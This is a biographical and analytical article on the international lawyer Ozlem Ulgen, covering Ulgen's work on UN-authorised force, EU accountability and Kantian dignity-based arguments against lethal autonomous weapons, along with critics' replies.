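# Ozlem Ulgen: career and work in international law and the ethics of AI

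## Who is Ozlem Ulgen, and what did they work on before AI?

Ozlem Ulgen is a British-based scholar of international law and ethics and an Associate Professor in Law at the University of Nottingham. Ulgen writes mainly about artificial intelligence and robotics, especially in war, and draws largely on Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy to argue that machines should not decide to kill people. Ulgen has served as an academic legal expert in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and has helped draft technical standards for ethical robots. The work on weapons came fairly late. Ulgen's earliest listed article, from 1997, is about military action authorised by the UN Security Council, and later ones cover policing, the European Union and the responsibility of companies. Some of this work appeared under the spelling Özlem Ülgen.

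### The law and the weapons

International humanitarian law limits how states and armed groups fight wars, including whom and what they may attack. It binds both sides, regardless of which was right to go to war. Its main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians, and Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains most of the rules on attacks. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and, if in doubt, treat a person as a civilian. They must not attack if they expect civilian losses that would be excessive compared with the military advantage they hope to gain. Commanders planning an attack must also check the target and choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as is feasible. In *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare* (2019), Ulgen interprets these rules as duties that require human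 judgment. Individuals can be held liable under them. For example, a commander who had reason to know that subordinates were about to commit war crimes, and did nothing to stop them, may be prosecuted.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The UN calls the lethal kind "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, but states have not agreed on a definition. Ulgen describes these weapons by their functions, as systems that use artificial intelligence and robotics to take over, to varying degrees, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Some systems with this sort of autonomy are already in service. Ulgen's examples include Germany's Mantis air defence system and Israel's Iron Fist, which protects vehicles against incoming fire. Both were built to stop munitions, but the harder legal and moral dispute is over machines that would attack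 people.

States have carried on that dispute in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up of the treaty's member states, has met on autonomous weapons since 2017. Its members have debated whether to write new rules and, if so, whether to make them legally binding. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The talks continued in 2026, with a session from 2 to 6 March and another scheduled to open on 31 August, according to Diomede, Elahi and colleagues, students who write for a class blog on AI.

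### Training and posts

Ulgen earned a bachelor's degree at Keele University, then a master's in law (LLM) and a doctorate at Nottingham, according to the University of Nottingham. Ulgen is a non-practising barrister, a lawyer who specialises in arguing cases in court, and a member of Gray's Inn, one of the four London societies that admit barristers in England and Wales. The university's profile of Ulgen has no dates for the degrees or the bar qualification and no title for the doctoral thesis.

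In their first academic posts, Ulgen lectured in public international law, the law that governs relations between states, at the universities of Aberdeen and Sheffield, and held visiting fellowships in Cambridge at Wolfson College and the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law. The profile lists these posts without years, so their order is uncertain.

Ulgen's next post was at Birmingham City University, and signatures on published articles give firmer dates for it. Ulgen was Senior Lecturer there when *Strengthening European Union Democratic Accountability Through National and Treaty-Based Pre-Legislative Controls* came out in 2015, and signed the 2019 article on warfare as Reader, a senior British academic rank just below professor. It is unclear when Ulgen arrived in Birmingham or exactly when the promotion came. Ulgen moved to Nottingham as Associate Professor in September 2021. Many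 British universities now use that title for the grades they once called Senior Lecturer and Reader, so the new title may not have meant a change of rank.

Ulgen's teaching still covers more subjects than the research on machines. At Nottingham, Ulgen teaches European Union law to undergraduates and offers master's courses on AI and robotics law, weapons law, and EU trade law and Brexit. According to Birmingham City University, Ulgen supervised one doctoral student there on the moral responsibility of child soldiers and another on how international disputes affect energy contracts in Palestine.

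### Force under the Security Council's authority

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with two main exceptions. A state may defend itself, alone or with allies, and the Security Council may order or authorise military action under Chapter VII. The Charter's drafters expected member states to make standing agreements to provide the Council with troops, but states never did. The Council instead authorised willing states to fight under their own command, first over Korea in 1950, then over Iraq in 1990, and later in several other crises of the 1990s, including those in Somalia, Rwanda, Haiti and Bosnia.

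In *The Security Council and the Decentralised Military Option* (1997), Ulgen and Nigel White, another international lawyer, defended the legality of this practice. They conceded that states were not strictly following Chapter VII, and that a government could use the Council's permission as cover for its own interests. That suspicion was understandable after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States led the planning and supplied about 540,000 of the coalition's more than 700,000 personnel. It was also unclear whether such operations were legally collective self-defence, humanitarian intervention with the Council's encouragement, or something distinct from both.

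White and Ulgen argued that these operations are collective enforcement operations with a sound basis in the Charter. They judged an operation by where its authority came from and whether its purpose was to restore peace. They considered it unimportant that the Council had set up a unified command for Korea and let it fly the UN flag, though some lawyers thought this gave the Korean operation a firmer basis than the Iraq one. They also argued that the rules governing such operations kept them under UN control and made the participating states accountable to the Council, and that states treated the operations as serving the UN's purposes.

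After the Gulf War, Western states attacked Iraq again in 1991, 1993 and 1996 and imposed no-fly zones over the north and south of the country. They relied on Security Council Resolution 688, which concerned the repression of Iraqi civilians. White and Ulgen rejected this justification because the resolution did not expressly authorise "necessary measures" to protect the Kurds or the Shi'ites.

Their claim about UN control is harder to accept than their claim about legality, and their own footnotes contain some of the evidence against it. In November 1994 the United States withdrew from a naval patrol in the Adriatic that the Council had authorised to enforce sanctions against Serbia. Two years later a Canadian-led force for Zaire decided, on its own assessment of the refugee crisis, not to intervene. States that had the Council's permission to act still decided for themselves whether to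 act or stop.

### A new police agency

Ulgen's next article on the university's list, *The UK's new serious organized crime agency (SOCA)*, appeared ten years later, in 2007, in the *International Review of Penal Law*. The Serious Organised Crime Agency, which began work in 2006, merged the National Crime Squad and the National Criminal Intelligence Service with the parts of the customs and immigration services that dealt with drug trafficking and people smuggling. Its officers could hold the powers of a constable, a customs officer and an immigration officer at the same time.

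Ulgen studied the combination of intelligence and law enforcement in one agency. Intelligence officers gather information that may never reach a courtroom and often want to keep its source secret, while investigators need evidence they can put before a judge. The agency struggled to combine the two. *In Perspective*, an account from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, reports complaints that officers were leaving because the agency did too little enforcement, and that inexperienced analysts remained. The agency replied that most of those who left were retiring. Parliament replaced the agency with the National Crime Agency in 2013.

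### Who controls European law?

Ulgen's longest argument outside the field of weapons is about the European Union. Like the 1997 article, it concerns states that have handed authority to an international body, and the need for someone to answer for how that authority is used. In the 2015 article, Ulgen argued that politicians misrepresent the EU when they say, as they often do, that it has a "democratic deficit", meaning that it makes laws that override national ones and voters have little control over the people who make them. Ulgen's objection was that this leaves out how much say the member states have.

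The argument starts from consent. A state joins the EU by ratifying its treaties, and national constitutions govern how it may do so. In the Netherlands, a ratified treaty can take effect in domestic law directly. In Britain it needs an act of Parliament, and the European Communities Act of 1972 gave the European treaties domestic effect. Parliament therefore chose to limit its own power. But Ulgen concluded that statute still did not fully control the royal prerogative, under which ministers ratify treaties in the Crown's name. A 2010 statute requires ministers to lay a treaty before Parliament for twenty-one sitting days, but it lets them override an objection from the House of Lords and skip the procedure in exceptional cases.

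Ulgen then compared the checks that countries apply before they accept new EU law. Germany requires two-thirds majorities in both chambers of its parliament for changes to the founding treaties, but no referendum. Its constitutional court did not call for one even when more than 37,000 people joined constitutional complaints against the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's rescue fund. Poland also relies on two-thirds majorities. Its lower house may choose a referendum instead, as it did for accession to the EU, but this is rare.

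Britain went much further. Its European Union Act of 2011 sorted EU decisions into three groups:

| What the act required | Examples |
|---|---|
| Approval by both Houses of Parliament | The EU's accession to the European Convention on Human Rights |
| An act of Parliament | Stronger rights for EU citizens to move, reside and vote; rules for electing members of the European Parliament |
| An act of Parliament and a referendum | Treaty revisions; new powers for the EU; an end to national vetoes in listed areas |

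Ulgen counted thirty-four uses of the word "referendum" in the act, against eleven of "act of parliament", and judged this reliance on referendums unprecedented among the member states. Some of the act's choices about when to hold a referendum also seemed wrong. It required one for changes to voting procedure, which many would find technical, but not for citizens' rights or European elections, which voters care about. Ulgen also worried about the quality of referendum campaigns, and wanted the Electoral Commission, which oversees British votes, to investigate and punish campaigns that misled the public.

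Consent is only part of the answer, because agreeing to a treaty decades ago does not mean a state has agreed to every later decision. Ulgen argued that the EU also earns some legitimacy itself by protecting rights, through its principles of citizenship and democracy. National parliaments add to this legitimacy because EU law lets them scrutinise draft legislation, use vetoes, and check that the EU respects subsidiarity, the principle that it should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Ulgen said these were powerful mechanisms of accountability if parliaments use them properly.

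Ulgen acknowledged that a control may exist and go unused, and that a country that holds referendums too readily may delay all the others. A critic of the EU could reply that powers that parliaments seldom use do little to close a democratic deficit, and the legal comparison alone cannot establish how often they use them. The British half of the comparison was also soon out of date, because the UK voted in June 2016 to leave the EU.

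Ulgen had also given written and oral evidence on the subject to a 2014 British government review of how far the EU's powers should reach. Ulgen returned to consent in a later chapter, *Can public and voluntary acts of consent confer legitimacy on the EU?* (2019). It is in the Cambridge University Press volume *Duelling for Supremacy*, pages 219 to 240, though some university lists place it in a different book.

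### Companies and human rights

Around the same time, Ulgen wrote *Boycotts, Funds, and Class Actions*, an article in the *Palestine Yearbook of International Law* about companies that help others violate human rights. Birmingham City University's *Browse by BCU Staff* dates it to 2016. The University of Nottingham's *Dr OZLEM ULGEN's Outputs* gives 2020 but lists it in the yearbook's volume for 2015, which suggests that 2020 is when the online edition came out.

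International human rights law places its duties chiefly on states, so people who want to hold a company to account often have to use other means. Customers or institutions can boycott the company by refusing to deal with it, and many claimants can sue it together in a class action. Ulgen's subtitle groups boycotts and class actions with funds as "democratic imperative mechanisms" against corporate complicity, which includes contributing to abuses that another party, often a government, commits.

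### General legal work after the turn to AI

Ulgen kept working on general law after turning to AI. Three later pieces appeared in, or were accepted by, *International Legal Materials*, a journal that reprints judgments and treaties with short introductions by specialists. These introductions explain a document rather than present the author's own theory, so the three notes are better evidence of Ulgen's range than of any position on the disputes.

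Two of them, from 2023, deal with judgments of late 2022. In the first judgment, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Scottish Parliament could not legislate for a referendum on independence. The second, *TU and RE v Google*, concerned two people who had asked Google to remove search links to articles they said were inaccurate. The EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine must remove such links when the person concerned shows that the information is manifestly inaccurate, and that the person need not first win a court case against the publisher.

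The third note, which the University of Nottingham lists under 2024 as in press, concerns *South Africa v. Israel*. South Africa brought the case before the International Court of Justice in December 2023, alleging breaches of the Genocide Convention in Gaza. It also asked for provisional measures, which are orders to prevent harm before the court decides a case. The court first granted some in January 2024. Ulgen had already written about provisional measures in a 2018 article on their use against "robot weapons".

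## How did Ulgen come to study autonomous weapons?

Ulgen presented a first draft of their article on "robot weapons" as a conference paper at Radboud University in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, in late May 2015. Their earlier published work shows no interest in weapons technology. The finished article, *"World Community Interest" Approach to Interim Measures on "Robot Weapons"* (2016), appeared in 2018 in a yearbook volume for 2016. Ulgen was still revising it in the summer of 2017, since it includes the number of states that supported a ban on autonomous weapons as of 30 July that year.

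In 2016 Ulgen wrote a paper on human dignity and autonomous weapons for the European Society of International Law. That December they took part in the UN conference that set up the Group of Governmental Experts. The following May, Brehm (2017) thanked Ulgen for comments on a draft of *Defending the Boundary*, a legal briefing on autonomous weapons from the Geneva Academy. By then Ulgen was working at Birmingham City University and held a visiting fellowship in Cambridge. They had joined Birmingham City in 2014, according to the university's *Promoting Human Dignity Worldwide*.

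Ulgen does not seem to have explained the change of subject in print. Ulgen's online profile describes the specialism without giving a reason for it. In September 2021 Ulgen gave a half-hour interview for the Graduate Institute, Geneva's podcast *Are lethal autonomous weapons ethical?*, but the published description mentions only the ethics of the weapons.

Judging from the work itself, Ulgen seems to have come to the study of weapons through the law of international courts. The call for papers for the Nijmegen conference, *Urgency and Human Rights* (2015), defined urgent cases as those aimed at preventing irreparable harm to people. A notice on the European Society's website, *Radboud University Nijmegen. Conference 'Urgency and Human Rights'*, included the question of whether courts could use interim measures to "order states to halt cooperation with drone attack operations". Ulgen's paper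 took up a very similar question and returned to the concern of the 1997 article, how an international body can control states that use force. The expert meetings on autonomous weapons that states had been holding in Geneva since 2014 may also have influenced the timing.

### The nuclear tests of 1973

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction to hear the case. On 22 June the Court ordered provisional measures anyway. It told all three governments not to make the dispute worse, and France to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on Australia, New Zealand or three Pacific territories linked to New Zealand.

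The Court based these orders on the right of Australia and New Zealand to keep their territory free of fallout. New Zealand had also argued on behalf of the wider world, citing peace, the environment and the health of future generations. The Court said the circumstances did not seem to require it to protect those other rights. Ulgen read this as not ruling out such claims in later cases, and treated the orders as a precedent for urgent action against a new weapons technology.

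The precedent had little practical effect at the time. France carried out more atmospheric tests in 1973 and 1974, and the Court closed the cases in December 1974 after France announced that it would stop. The Court did not hold that its provisional measures are legally binding until 2001, in a case between Germany and the United States.

### From fallout to "robot weapons"

Ulgen took the phrase "world community interest" from a 1981 book in which the lawyer Jerome Elkind described New Zealand's pleadings. Ulgen defined it as an issue that affects humanity, goes beyond the interests of individual states and typically needs international regulation. Elkind had argued that courts everywhere issue interim orders chiefly to keep the parties from resorting to violence, which they may do if they expect to suffer an irreparable injury or "to endure an unendurable situation". Ulgen applied both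 ideas to robot weapons, arguing that the people they kill suffer an irreparable injury and that those living under them, who never know when or whom they will strike, are in an unendurable situation. Ulgen concluded that the Court could order a state to stop using robot weapons on three grounds: to keep a dispute from getting worse, to protect human rights, and to prevent breaches of international humanitarian law.

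"Robot weapons" is a much broader term than "autonomous weapons". Ulgen used it to cover drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper, whose remote crew decides when to fire, as well as 3D-printed weapons and technology that enhances soldiers' bodies. In the article's main example, which is hypothetical, Pakistan sues the United States over drone strikes on its territory and asks the Court to halt them until it rules on whether they are lawful.

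Pakistan would first have to show that the Court probably had jurisdiction, which depends on both states' consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985, during Nicaragua's case against it over US support for armed rebels. Ulgen therefore relied on a 1959 treaty of friendship and commerce between the United States and Pakistan, under which disputes about its "interpretation or application" go to the Court. Nicaragua had successfully used a similar clause. Ulgen argued that drone strikes violate the treaty's purpose, because its preamble refers to strengthening peace and friendship.

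This is the weakest step in the argument. In 1996, in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the Court held that a promise of peace and friendship in a similar treaty could not give it jurisdiction by itself. It took the case because the attacks might have interfered with commerce, which that treaty also protected. Pakistan would probably need to show comparable commercial harm, and deaths in a village do not clearly qualify.

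There must also be a legal dispute between the two states. In October 2016 the Court dismissed cases that the Marshall Islands had brought against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom over nuclear disarmament. It held that no dispute existed unless the other state knew, or must have known, that the Marshall Islands opposed its position. The essay *Nuclear Weapons and the Court* criticises this as a new requirement that misuses the Court's earlier decisions. Ulgen cited Judge James Crawford, who argued in a dissent in one of these cases that a dispute can take shape in talks among many states. Pakistan should pass the Court's test because it has protested publicly about drone strikes, but a state that had only criticised autonomous weapons in general terms at Geneva might fail it.

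A government would also have to be willing to sue. Ulgen thought any state should be able to bring such a claim, but that only a directly affected state was likely to do so. Of the countries where the United States had used drones, only Pakistan seemed to have a route to the International Court. In 2013 the High Court in Peshawar held that the strikes violated Pakistan's sovereignty and called on the government to complain to the UN Secretary-General, but Pakistan did not take the United States to the International Court. Its case would be much weaker if it had agreed to the strikes. Ulgen noted that reports of consent under former president Pervez Musharraf had not been officially confirmed, although one of the reports cited, from CNN, says Musharraf himself admitted to a secret deal.

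Finally, Pakistan would have to show a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. People who complained about nuclear weapons to human rights bodies had repeatedly failed on this point. When 6,588 Dutch citizens objected to the deployment of nuclear cruise missiles in the Netherlands, the UN Human Rights Committee replied that their right to life was neither violated nor in imminent danger. It also rejected a complaint from French citizens about underground nuclear tests in Polynesia. Ulgen considered this standard too strict for slow harms such as those from radiation, but expected claims about robot weapons to meet it more easily because these weapons kill at once.

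That is plausible for drones already in use. Ulgen cited one study of about 280 strikes in Pakistan that classed some 17% of the dead as non-militants, and another, of 114 strikes, that put the civilian share at 32%. Although the figures differ widely, either would help show that further deaths were likely. They are poor evidence about autonomous weapons, because human operators chose the targets. A state that wanted to stop an autonomous weapon before its first use would face the same difficulty as the Dutch citizens.

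### Duties before a weapon is used

Ulgen's next legal article dealt with that earlier stage and looked mainly to national courts. It appeared in *The Military Law and the Law of War Review*, but records of its volume and year conflict. Birmingham City University's staff list gives volume 55 and 2017. The university's account for the national research assessment gives volume 56, pages 135 to 168, also in 2017, while the University of Nottingham gives volume 56 and 2018. Volume 56 is more likely to be right. The journal's own link for the article is labelled "2017-2018", which would explain why both years appear.

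The article starts from *Smith v Ministry of Defence*, a 2013 UK Supreme Court case. Soldiers who had served in Iraq, and relatives of soldiers killed there, sued the ministry. Some of the claims arose from one British tank firing on another. The claimants said the ministry should have supplied devices that identify friendly vehicles and equipment that shows tank crews exactly where they are and where their sights are pointing. The ministry relied on combat immunity, a doctrine that bars negligence claims over what armed forces do in battle.

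The Court held, by four votes to three, that combat immunity did not extend to earlier decisions about equipment and training, so the claims could go to trial. It did not find that the ministry had been negligent, and it warned trial judges against imposing duties that were unrealistic or too burdensome. In *Pre-deployment Common Law Duty of Care and Article 36 Obligations*, Ulgen asked whether the same reasoning covers a government's decisions to develop, test and buy autonomous weapons, whether injured civilians could rely on it, and whether manufacturers and telecommunications companies might also owe a duty of care.

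The argument also relies on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider, for example, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. Ulgen described this review as a continuous assessment during development and testing, and asked whether it amounts to a duty of due diligence that soldiers and civilians could enforce domestically.

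Negligence law compensates people harmed by carelessness, while Article 36 requires a legal check but does not provide for compensation. The two might do more together, since Article 36 could help to show what careful preparation involves and the common law could give an injured person a way to sue.

Suppose the British army buys a robotic vehicle that finds and fires at enemy trucks by itself. The manufacturer and the army have tested it only in clear weather. In a dust storm it mistakes a British patrol for the enemy and wounds a soldier. The soldier would probably lose a claim about the officer's decision to send the vehicle into battle, because combat immunity is likely to cover that decision. A claim about the decision to accept the vehicle without testing it in dust would have a better chance after *Smith*. The soldier would still have to prove that the ministry owed a duty to run such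 tests, that it was careless not to, and that proper tests would have prevented the injury. The claim of carelessness would be stronger if a competent Article 36 review would have included checking whether the vehicle could recognise its targets in dust.

The combination has limits. International humanitarian law does little to protect soldiers from their own side's weapons, so a vehicle could pass an Article 36 review and still be unsafe for the troops around it. States often keep their reviews secret, which makes it hard for a claimant to learn what the reviewers knew. A foreign civilian wounded by the same vehicle would face the further problem that *Smith* concerned the ministry's duties to its own forces.

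### The Geneva Conventions at seventy

In the 2019 article on the seventieth anniversary of the Geneva Conventions, Ulgen extended this concern with preparation to a weapon's whole life and called the idea the "human agency continuum". Officials, lawyers, engineers and programmers must exercise judgment while they design and review a weapon, and commanders must do so when they choose it and decide to attack. States at the Geneva talks used phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "human supervision" interchangeably, but Ulgen cared less about the phrase than about what people do. Someone who merely flips a switch to start an attack does not have adequate control. An AI system that helps soldiers assess targets may be lawful, as long as it supplements their judgment and people can monitor the weapon and turn it off.

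Ulgen also relied on the Martens Clause, a provision from the Hague peace conference of 1899. The clause was a compromise between small states, which wanted the law to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army as lawful combatants, and the great powers, which disagreed. Where no treaty covers a case, people remain protected under the clause by custom and by "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". Ulgen argued that states must therefore judge any new weapon by the interests of humanity, even if no treaty mentions it.

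In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the Martens clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. The clause is therefore unlikely to outlaw autonomous weapons by itself.

Ulgen was more critical of Article 36 here. It does not define "weapon", so states can decide what to review. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol but does conduct reviews, classes uncrewed combat aircraft as "platforms" and excludes them from review. States do not have to show their reviews to anyone or accept one another's findings, so Ulgen called the system self-regulation. Ulgen wanted some form of international monitoring, and repeated reviews of systems that learn or that engineers modify.

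Ulgen also proposed widening command responsibility, the liability of commanders for their subordinates' war crimes, so that "subordinates" would include the designers, programmers and manufacturers who create and maintain a weapon. This is hard to fit into the existing doctrine because a commander in the field rarely controls a contractor's programmers, and a programming mistake is not usually a war crime.

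Lawyers are still working out what Article 36 requires. Buchan (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Reading, examines whether it binds states outside the Protocol, who must carry out reviews, and when. Buchan also argues that reviews can help commanders learn how to use AI lawfully. An army could benefit from such reviews even without the international monitoring that Ulgen wanted.

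## Why does Ulgen think machines should not decide to kill?

Ulgen's central claim is that a state violates a person's human dignity when it lets a machine decide to kill them, even if the machine picks a lawful target. Ulgen uses dignity in the sense given by Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who held that every rational being has a worth that forbids treating them merely as a means. Ulgen (2017) set out the philosophical basis for this claim in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, shortly before the Group of Governmental Experts first met.

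Other opponents of autonomous weapons had already appealed to dignity, including Christof Heyns in 2013, when he was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Ulgen, who cites Heyns's later work, tried to derive the objection from Kant's moral theory as a whole.

### The argument from Kant

Kant held that people can test a moral rule by asking whether everyone could act on it. Ulgen uses his example of the lying promise. If everyone made promises they did not intend to keep, nobody would believe a promise, so there would be no point in making one. Another version of Kant's test requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means.

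Ulgen's argument against autonomous weapons uses both versions of the test. It has roughly five premises:

1. A moral rule must be one that everyone could act on.
2. Only beings with a will of their own can make such rules, because they can reason about what to do, set aside their own desires and hold themselves to the result. Machines have no such will.
3. Human beings have this capacity, which makes each of them an "objective end", with a worth that nothing else can replace.
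4. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon to kill a person, hoping to prevent later harm to others, is pursuing a "relative end", a lesser value that something else could replace.
5. A relative end cannot justify destroying an objective end.

Ulgen concludes that killing people with autonomous weapons violates their dignity. This applies to enemy soldiers and criminals too, because dignity depends on having the capacity to reason, not on using it well.

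A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would reply that killing one person may save several others. Ulgen answers that weighing lives this way treats those killed as objects and ranks some people's dignity above others'. But Ulgen acknowledges that the law of war includes a similar calculation in proportionality, its rule against excessive civilian losses.

Ulgen makes an exception for systems that only track and identify people. For example, a drone might class a man as a fighter and follow him, and an officer might then study the evidence and decide whether to attack. Ulgen's objection would not apply to the drone's part, provided the officer really decides. In later work Ulgen warned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgment. An officer with that bias might approve every target the drone suggests.

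In the 2017 paper, Ulgen also objects to how autonomous weapons distribute risk. A state that replaces its soldiers with machines keeps them safe while still killing enemy soldiers, and Ulgen argues that this raises its own soldiers' dignity above that of their targets. But armies have always tried to protect their own troops, and in an article on duties of care, Ulgen considered whether soldiers could sue a government that sent them to war with unsafe equipment. If a government owes its soldiers protection, it can hardly wrong the enemy just by protecting them. The objection is stronger against protecting soldiers "at all costs", Ulgen's phrase, than against protecting them in general.

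### Status and respectful treatment

Ulgen had already applied Kant to weapons in the 2016 conference paper, later published in a journal as *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Ulgen, 2020). In it, Ulgen divided dignity into two strands. The first is a status that gives people rights and duties. Ulgen argued that autonomous weapons deny people's equality and weaken the duty not to harm others. The second is respectful treatment, which Ulgen thought impossible when machines replace human combatants, because replacing them debases human life.

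Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, summarises the 2016 version of Ulgen's argument. The inequality is again in risk, because one side's soldiers leave the battlefield while their targets face more danger. Ulgen also mentioned the burns caused by certain Hellfire missiles and the stress on civilians living under constant threat of attack.

Human crews also fire Hellfire missiles, so the burns and the stress don't depend on autonomy. An earlier abstract of the paper uses Ulgen's broad term "robot weapons". Ulgen changed this to "autonomous weapons" in the published abstract but still included drones with remote pilots, so some of the argument was about drones from the start. The point about suffering could also favour autonomy. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics*, an article on military ethics, points out that imprecise weapons have often left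 people to die slowly, so a more precise weapon that killed at once might be an improvement.

Ulgen (2022), in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, extended the two strands to civilian life. People have the status of agents who can reason, judge and choose, and treating them respectfully means not letting technology reduce those abilities. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, exam boards used algorithms to grade students who could not sit their exams. Norway's data protection authority objected that the International Baccalaureate's algorithm had treated students unfairly, and asked for corrected grades. Ulgen thought it immoral to reduce students to statistics. Ulgen also said that Facebook treated its users as mere means when it altered their news feeds in an experiment on their emotions.

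In the chapter, Ulgen relies on Kant's distinction between two kinds of judgment. In determinant judgment, a person applies a known rule to a case, while in reflective judgment, the person has the case but must find the rule. Ulgen describes an official who swears that a defendant would be safe in prison because prisons must meet a list of legal and ethical requirements. An algorithm could produce the same list. A judge has to consider whether this particular prison meets those requirements and what would happen to this particular defendant, and Ulgen says algorithms cannot do this.

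The chapter's proposals for civilian AI include telling people when a machine is making a decision about them, letting them opt out, and giving them access to a human who can change the result. These remedies suit exam grades, but someone killed by a weapon cannot appeal. This helps to explain why Ulgen would regulate most civilian systems but opposes letting weapons decide to kill.

More recently, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) made a related argument about chatbots in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*. They say chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities that real respect between persons requires, so people who treat a chatbot as a moral agent may offend their own dignity. Ulgen is more concerned with what institutions do to people through machines.

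### A duty not to harm in war

The 2017 paper treats the duty not to harm others as a model of a universal rule, but lists warfare among the exceptions. An argument about weapons needs a duty that applies during war, and Ulgen (2022) tries to supply one in *The Cosmopolitan “No-Harm” Duty in Warfare*.

Ulgen draws on the "no-harm" principle of international environmental law, which requires states to prevent activities on their territory from seriously damaging other countries. Ulgen argues that a similar duty of restraint applies in war and is much older than utilitarianism. Ulgen traces this duty through the Stoics, Christianity, Islam, Judaism, African traditional culture, Hinduism and Confucianism, and finds it in the modern rules on distinction and proportionality.

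This changes Ulgen's account of proportionality. In 2017 Ulgen said the rule reflected utilitarian calculation, which was awkward for a Kantian who also relied on the law of war. If the rule comes from an older duty to limit harm, Ulgen can defend it without accepting that commanders may sacrifice lives for any greater good. The survey of traditions also helps answer the objection that the argument depends on one European philosopher.

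It does less to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Traditions that agree on restraint may still disagree about machines, and a duty to limit harm could favour an autonomous weapon if it killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Ulgen still needs the argument from dignity to rule out such a weapon.

### Does the argument apply only to autonomous weapons?

Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, raised the most direct difficulty for Kantian arguments of this kind in a 2018 post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, though without naming Ulgen. Pop accepted that being killed by an autonomous weapon destroys a person's ability to make choices, but pointed out that being killed by a missile, a piloted drone or an air strike does too.

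Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, turns this into a test. Supporters of a ban need a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. Ulgen's work suggests three candidates:

| Means of killing | Aims to prevent later harm | Keeps the attacker out of danger | Lets a machine choose whom to kill |
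|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier with a rifle | Yes | No | No |
| Long-range artillery | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Drone with a remote pilot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth and fifth premises of the 2017 argument use only the first feature. A soldier who shoots an enemy to protect the rest of the patrol also kills in the hope of preventing harm. If that is a relative end, the premises rule out almost all killing in war, even though Ulgen is not a pacifist.

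The second feature applies to drones and, to a lesser extent, to artillery. Ulgen partly accepts this. In the 2017 paper, Ulgen objects to the loss of face-to-face killing and names remote pilots among those who do not witness the consequences. The 2022 chapter adds that drone pilots have shown moral disengagement and trouble identifying targets. To be consistent, Ulgen would also have to object to gunners who shell a position many miles away, but few people think artillery violates dignity just because of its range.

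That leaves the third feature, to which Ulgen could add the premise that only someone who understands what a death means may decide to cause it. Rosert and Sauer (2019) defend almost the same principle in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to a data point and that upholding dignity requires humans to make all life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. With this premise, Ulgen could allow the rifle and the piloted drone while opposing the autonomous weapon. A landmine would probably violate dignity too, since nobody decides to kill the person who steps on it. Ulgen could accept that, although states banned anti-personnel mines mainly because the mines strike civilians and soldiers indiscriminately.

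The new premise also has problems. Soldiers sometimes shoot out of hatred or without thinking, and gunners rarely know who is in the building they hit. Ulgen could reply that a soldier who fails to deliberate neglects a duty that a machine cannot have. But then the wrong lies in the attacker's conduct, and the machine's victim is no worse off than if a careless soldier had fired. Rosert and Sauer disagree. They say that a death nobody meaningfully chose is arbitrary, and that a society that no longer has to think about killing may lose touch with its humanitarian norms. Their second point seems stronger, because that harm would continue after the victim has died.

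In Sparrow's *Robots and respect*, the strongest version of the argument from respect depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a tool of the commander who sends it, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Sparrow thinks this weaker version is still enough to support a ban. Ulgen's second premise fits the weaker version better, because a machine with no will looks more like a tool than a killer. If it is a tool, a human being has decided to kill, though perhaps without knowing whom.

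Pop also considers whether, if dignity means high rank, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult. This would mean that animals and viruses violate the dignity of the people they kill, which Pop finds implausible. Ulgen can avoid this problem because in Ulgen's work "status" means equal rights and duties among people. A government that sends a machine makes a choice that can be wrong, whereas nobody chooses to send the virus in an ordinary illness.

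### Is dignity too vague?

Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, thinks that writers on autonomous weapons use the word "dignity" too loosely. According to Sharkey, he would apply it only to individuals and tie it to a short list of basic rights, including the rights not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means. He accepts that autonomous weapons could frighten civilians so badly that it violates their dignity, but other weapons can do the same, and he does not think that a machine's decision to kill is degrading in itself.

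Birnbacher also limits his concern to civilians because, he says, soldiers are "part of the game". In Ulgen's argument, soldiers have the same dignity as everyone else, and Ulgen has the better case on this point. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, observes that the law already forbids killing soldiers by treachery or with unnecessary suffering, so a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill can still be wronged by the method. But Zając rejects most arguments from dignity because they repeat other objections in grander language. Zając makes an exception for the argument that a machine cannot show mercy, but does not think it justifies a global ban.

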